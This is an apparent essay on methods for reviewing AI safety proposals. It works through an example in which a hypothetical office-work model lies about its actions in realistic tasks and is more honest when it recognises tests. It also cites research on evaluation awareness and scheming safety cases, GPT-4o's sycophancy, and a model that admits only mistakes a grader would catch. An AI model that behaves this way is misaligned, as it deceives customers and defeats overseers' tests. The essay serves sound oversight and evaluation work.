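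The size of the trial depends on how much reviewers differ from one another. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found in the first paper. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d flaws between two methods, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each method needs about 15.7 × 1.9² / d² reviews:

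| Difference in the average number of flaws found, out of nine | Reviews needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 227 |

A trial with 57 reviews per method could therefore detect an improvement in recall of about 11 percentage points. With teams of four, each method would have 228 reviewer places to fill. The company could get enough reviews from six proposals by having ten teams review each one with each method. Comparing the methods on the same proposals also prevents an unusually easy proposal from favouring one method.

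These figures are only a starting point, because teams may vary less than individual reviewers, and a small pilot would show by how much. The company would also have to count each review, not each planted flaw, as one result, because a careful team will find more of the flaws than a careless one. Liu and Yang made this kind of adjustment for repeated audits of the same model. Treating all 72 audits as independent would have given a 95 per cent interval of about 88 to 99 per cent for their success rate, and the adjustment widened it to between 80 and 99 per cent.

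Few companies could follow enough real proposals to show that a review method prevents failures. If 10 per cent of proposals failed after an ordinary review and 5 per cent after a better one, a trial would need about 430 proposals for each method to detect the difference reliably. But a company can keep every review's findings and, when a problem emerges later, check whether the reviewers had listed it. Twenty such problems would give a rough estimate of the share of real flaws that reviewers find, which planted flaws can't provide.

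## How should an alignment team or an AI company review a proposal?

No AI company has published a trial like that, so a team reviewing a proposal now has to rely on uneven evidence. One reasonable procedure for a big decision, such as whether to release a model, has seven steps. The costs are rough estimates.

| Step | Who and how long | Person-hours | Mainly improves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
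| 1. Write down the claim | 2 authors, half a day | 8 | Noticing | Judgement only |
| 2. Hold a premortem | 8 people, 90 minutes | 12 | Noticing, voicing | Real flaws, in one experiment |
| 3. Draft a rival plan | 4 people, 2 days | 64 | Noticing, repair | Weaker outcomes |
| 4. Find people who disagree | 20 people for 10 minutes, then 3 for 2 days | 51 | Voicing, acceptance | Weaker outcomes |
| 5. Pay outsiders to break the claim | 3 outsiders for 2 weeks, 1 engineer for 20 hours | 260 | Noticing, acceptance | Real flaws, repeatedly |
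| 6. Add AI reviews | 2 engineers, 1 day | 16 | Noticing | Real flaws, in scientific papers |
| 7. Answer every objection in writing | 1 decision maker for half a day, 2 authors for a day | 20 | Acceptance, repair | Judgement only |

"Real flaws" means that researchers checked whether the method found flaws known to exist. "Weaker outcomes" means that they measured things like judges' ratings or choices in a classroom exercise. "Judgement only" means that only reasoning and anecdotes support the step.

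The total is about 430 hours, or 2.7 months of one person's time, and outsiders account for 56 per cent of it. This estimate may be too low. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of one published safety case that took six people, each working one day a week, three months, or about four person-months in total.

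### The proposal

Suppose a company has built an AI model that does office work, such as paying invoices, and then tells customers what it did. If it lies in these reports, customers may not discover its mistakes until they have lost money. The company's safety team has written:

> We recommend releasing the model to all customers on 1 March. We ran 1,000 test conversations in which it had a reason to lie, and it was honest in 960. Our pass mark is 950. The model is honest enough to release.

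The score is realistic. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 95.4 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

### Step 1: Write down the claim, its assumptions and what would prove it wrong

Nobody can disprove "honest enough", because the team hasn't defined it. Real safety cases have the same problem. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett and colleagues had to define severe harm themselves before they could review the argument. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

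The safety team therefore has to estimate how often the model will lie in real use. It lied in 4 per cent of the tests that gave it a reason to. If 1 real task in 50 gives it a reason, it will lie in about 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 of all tasks, or 8 in 10,000. The company decides that it can accept 10 in 10,000, which allows the model to lie in up to 5 per cent of the tasks that tempt it. The team rewrites the proposal:

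> We claim that in the three months after release, the model will lie about its work in no more than 10 tasks in 10,000. This assumes (A) that no more than 1 real task in 50 gives it a reason to lie, and (B) that when it has a reason to lie, it is as honest with customers as in our tests. We are wrong if it lies in more than 5 per cent of realistic tasks that give it a reason to, or if checks after release find more than 10 lies in 10,000 tasks.

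The first way of being wrong matters more, because the company can look for it before any customer uses the model.

### Step 2: Hold a silent premortem

The company invites four people who worked on the honesty tests and four who didn't. The leader asks everyone to imagine that it is June and the company has withdrawn the model because it lied to thousands of customers. Everyone spends ten minutes silently writing down reasons this happened. They spend another ten minutes finishing the sentence "We could have prevented this by..." for each reason, before anyone reads aloud.

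The second round is there because participants in *Problems with Premortems* tended to blame imagined failures on things they couldn't control. Nobody has tested whether it helps. In the example it turns excuses into work that the team could do:

| Reason for the failure | "We could have prevented this by..." |
|---|---|
| A journalist tricked the model into lying | Testing it against people who were trying to make it lie |
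| Customers' tasks went wrong more often than we expected | Measuring how often tasks go wrong instead of guessing 1 in 50 |
| The model could tell our tests from real work | Building tests from real tasks and checking whether it could tell the difference |

The third and most worrying reason is that models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three big developers did better than that developer's older ones.

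These models were answering a direct question, and the study didn't measure whether they think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether doing so changes their behavior. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was aligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Checking a model's reasoning for such remarks isn't enough to rule out this awareness. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being tested and didn't always put it into words.

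The team adds a line to the proposal:

> Known way to fail: The model may recognise our tests and be more honest in them than with customers. We have not checked.

Premortems may work less well for alignment researchers than for the managers and engineers in the torpedo experiment. Those participants had years of experience with projects that went wrong, so imagining a failure could remind them of things they had seen. An AI system, unlike a torpedo, can fail by behaving differently because it recognises a test. Few researchers have watched this happen, so they have fewer memories to draw on.

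### Step 3: Have a second group draft a rival plan

Four people who didn't design the tests now take the opposite of assumption B. They suppose that the model is honest in tests because it recognises them. The score of 960 would then show that the model knows what honesty looks like, but very little about how it treats customers. The group has two days to write the plan it would recommend if this were true:

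> An alternative is to release the model to only 200 customers. A program would compare each of the model's reports with the log of what the model did, and alert the customer if they don't match.

Experiments found rival plans no better overall than plain criticism, so a small team could save most of the 64 hours by asking one person to attack assumption B. For a release decision, though, a rival plan gives managers an option besides yes or no. The experiments may understate or overstate the value of a rival plan here, because their case studies supplied all the necessary information, while nobody at the company yet knows whether assumption B is true.

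Barrett and colleagues similarly wrote three "counter-cases" against Google DeepMind's argument. They also looked for counterexamples to its premise that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, but one counterexample is enough to show that the premise needs a better defence.

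People from outside the field can help criticise alignment work. Both accidents happened outside AI, and somebody who knows only AI might not have thought of them. Some researchers will object that outsiders don't know enough, and the objection has some merit. Barrett and colleagues report that the team members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems on a first reading, although they give no figures. The reviewers all read the safety case separately before discussing it, so that nobody would just follow the most confident person. When they went back to their first notes at the end, they found several important doubts that nobody had pursued, including that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A company can avoid losing such doubts by keeping them all, even the naive ones, on a single numbered list from the first day. An expert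 can usually answer a naive doubt in a few minutes.

### Step 4: Find people who already disagree

The easiest way to find genuine dissenters is a private poll, but the wording matters. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a less than 50 per cent chance, so employees who thought the chance was 45 per cent had to give the same answer as those who thought it was zero.

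Five employees first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It recommended neutral wording, more participants and letting people answer with any percentage.

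The company in the example asks 20 people who have used the model, "What is the probability that this claim is false?" Seventeen answer less than 10 per cent and three answer at least 40 per cent. The company gives those three people two days each to look for evidence. One remembers the model telling her that it had checked a supplier's bank details, but the log shows it hadn't.

Three of the 20 people we asked dissented, putting the chance that the claim is false at 40 per cent or more. One found a false report in ordinary use.

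The two days are important because a hunch is easy to overrule. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

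One failure isn't enough to judge how much weight such impressions deserve, since testers may also have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out fine. These testers had mostly worried about tone and style, and the company hadn't flagged sycophancy as a problem in its hands-on testing. With two days to collect examples, the testers might have identified the sycophancy.

Leading AI companies seem to have enough dissenters. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Protecting people who object is harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, lets employees report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and commits the company to protecting them from retaliation. That protection may not cover an engineer who merely thinks an honesty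 test is weak, because she isn't reporting a breach. A company could extend it to anyone who objects during a review, and keep managers from seeing their staff's poll answers.

Dissent may also help less on a new alignment problem than it did in the student experiments, because the decisive fact may be one that nobody has discovered.

### Step 5: Pay outsiders to break the claim by experiment

The company hires three outsiders, shows them the whole proposal and pays them for their time, plus a bonus if they show that the claim is false. The outsiders write 500 tasks that give the model a reason to lie. In one, a payment fails without warning and the model can either admit it or report success. The logs record what happened, so nobody has to guess whether the model lied.

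The model gets each task twice, once in the company's usual test format and once rebuilt to look like a customer's work. Before starting, the outsiders check that the model can't distinguish the rebuilt tasks from real ones, using a method like Li and colleagues'. They use real records from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like a real record seemed came from which model produced it.

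| Format | Tasks | Lies | Expected lies per 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 500 | 20 (4%) | 8 |
| Rebuilt to look real | 500 | 60 (12%) | 24 |

The last column again assumes that 1 real task in 50 gives the model a reason to lie. Allowing for chance, the second figure could be between about 19 and 30, which is well above the company's limit of 10. The claim is therefore false, although the experiment doesn't prove that the model recognised the usual tests, since the rebuilt tasks might differ in other ways.

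> The model lied 12 per cent of the time in realistic tasks that gave it a reason to lie. This exceeded our limit of 5 per cent, so we withdraw the claim.

This step has the best evidence because outsiders have repeatedly broken defences that passed their authors' tests. Most of those defences were for image classifiers, where anyone can see whether a label is wrong. To test a proposal about honesty, outsiders need tasks where the truth is known, and they will miss any kind of lie that can't be detected from the logs. If the proposal is a theory about future models, they may have nothing to run.

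Companies often say that their models and methods are too secret to show to outsiders. Barrett and colleagues accept that some information has to stay confidential, but suggest that a company should at least say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers. Recent practice suggests this is feasible. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and said whether it thought the redactions were reasonable. METR also said in its joint study of four AI companies that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

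Such arrangements work only if the company can't suppress the reviewers' opinion. For its spring 2026 review of the staff survey, METR agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### Step 6: Add several independent AI reviews

The company has three AI models from different developers each review the proposal twice. Each model gets only the document for the first review, and can also search the test conversations, the training data and the logs for the second. Two engineers merge the results into 45 objections and spend a day checking them, about 20 minutes on each.

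Five of the reported flaws turn out to be real. The most interesting is that 110 of the original 1,000 test conversations were nearly identical to the model's training examples. If the model was honest in all 110, it scored 850 out of 890 on the rest, or 95.5 per cent. The flaw barely changes the result, so a team that only counted flaws would give it too much weight.

> Correction: 110 of our test conversations resembled training examples. Without them, the score falls from 96 to as low as 95.5 per cent.

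Since this step takes little effort, a team might do it right after writing down the claim and again at the end. An early review could have caught the copied conversations before anyone relied on the score. But AI reviewers may miss an assumption the authors never wrote down.

### Step 7: Require written answers from someone who can delay the release

One person with the authority to postpone the release now answers every objection on the list. For each, she has to accept it, reject it with a reason, or order a test by a certain date. Some of her answers are:

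| Objection | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies more in realistic tasks | Accepted | No general release until it passes a new test |
| "1 task in 50" is a guess | Accepted | Engineers measure the true figure during a limited release |
| Test conversations resembled training data | Accepted | The safety team replaces all 110 by 15 March |
| A journalist could trick the model into lying | Rejected, because the claim covers ordinary customers' work | The security team considers it separately |

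The final proposal is very different from the first:

> We recommend releasing the model to 200 customers on 1 April. We do not claim that it is honest enough for general release. A program will compare each of the model's reports with the log and alert the customer if the two differ. We will review this decision after any update to the model, after any serious lie that the program misses, and in any case by 1 July.

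The new plan depends on the program that compares reports with logs. Nobody has attacked that program yet, so the outsiders should do so before 1 April.

The dates at the end matter because a correct safety argument can become wrong. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after reports of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Google DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but Barrett and colleagues criticised it for not tying this limit to anything measurable.

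The main argument for answering objections in writing is that they otherwise disappear, but no controlled study has tested the practice. Under Anthropic's policy, employees look for weaknesses in each risk report. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, and then to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. But the policy's rules for these reports don't require anyone to answer each comment in writing.

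METR's spring review is a better model for this step. METR listed its disagreements one by one and graded each as minor, significant or critical. It later published two versions of the review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that took into account the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Comparing them shows that the main thing METR expected Anthropic to fix was the misreported survey answer, and that most of METR's objections to Anthropic's reasoning remained.

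### Would the review only be theatre?

A company could carry out all seven steps, release the model on 1 March whatever the review found, and have records that make it look careful. This is a serious objection, because a review that can't change anything may be worse than no review if it reassures people.

The power to request an outside review helps only if someone uses it. In discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review and hadn't. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of being sent the report, but it doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the trust review it.

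An employee who suspects that reviews are a formality can read the written answers to objections from the last ten. If the decision maker rejected every serious objection, either the proposals were unusually good or the employee is right. Planting a few flaws in the next proposal would help show which.

A review can be weak even if its conclusion is sound. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report, including METR's own tests and the months without trouble since the model's release. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have those months of experience.

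### How much delay is reasonable?

The full procedure takes about four weeks if the second group and the dissenters work at the same time. METR's spring review took just over seven weeks from receiving the private evidence to delivering its final versions. A month is a long time for a company whose competitors keep releasing new models, and customers also have to wait longer for a useful model.

The company can save time by stopping as soon as a step finds a fatal flaw. Barrett and colleagues noticed major gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case very early. They write that if they had been working closely with the developer, they could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing information. In the example, the experiment in step 5 is conclusive, so the company could start retraining the model before anyone reads an AI review.

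The team or company should also match the review to the possible harm. A new version that only corrects spelling doesn't need three outside reviewers for two weeks. But a company can underestimate a change, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

### A short version for one researcher with an afternoon

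An alignment researcher with a new idea needs a different kind of review. If eight colleagues spend the first week listing ways the idea could fail, she may drop it too early or stop sharing her ideas. Nearly every promising method has obvious problems at the start. Barrett and colleagues worried that companies might similarly stop publishing safety cases if doing so only attracts criticism.

The solution is to leave out the decision. Nobody is asking whether to approve the idea, so the purpose of the afternoon is to find the cheapest experiment that could show what is wrong with it:

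| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 30 | Write down the claim, its assumptions and a result that would prove it wrong |
| 20 | Assume the idea failed, list the causes, and find a decision of your own behind each |
| 30 | Argue for the opposite of the most doubtful assumption |
| 60 | Get criticism from two AI models, one of which can see your data and code, and check it |
| 30 | Talk to a colleague who doubts the idea |
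| 50 | Run the smallest useful experiment, or design it if it will take longer |
| 20 | Write an answer to each serious objection |

The premortem is short because the evidence for doing one alone is poor. The conversation with a sceptical colleague is probably more useful, and the researcher should choose someone with whom criticism won't damage the relationship.

Suppose a researcher thinks that rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes will make it honest. The opposite assumption is that the model will learn to admit only the mistakes that the grader would have caught anyway. To test this, she gives a model trained this way 20 tasks where its mistake is obvious to the grader and 20 where only she can see it. The model admits 18 of the obvious mistakes and 4 of the hidden ones. Her claim is false as written, but she now knows to try rewarding the model for admitting mistakes that the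 grader can't see.
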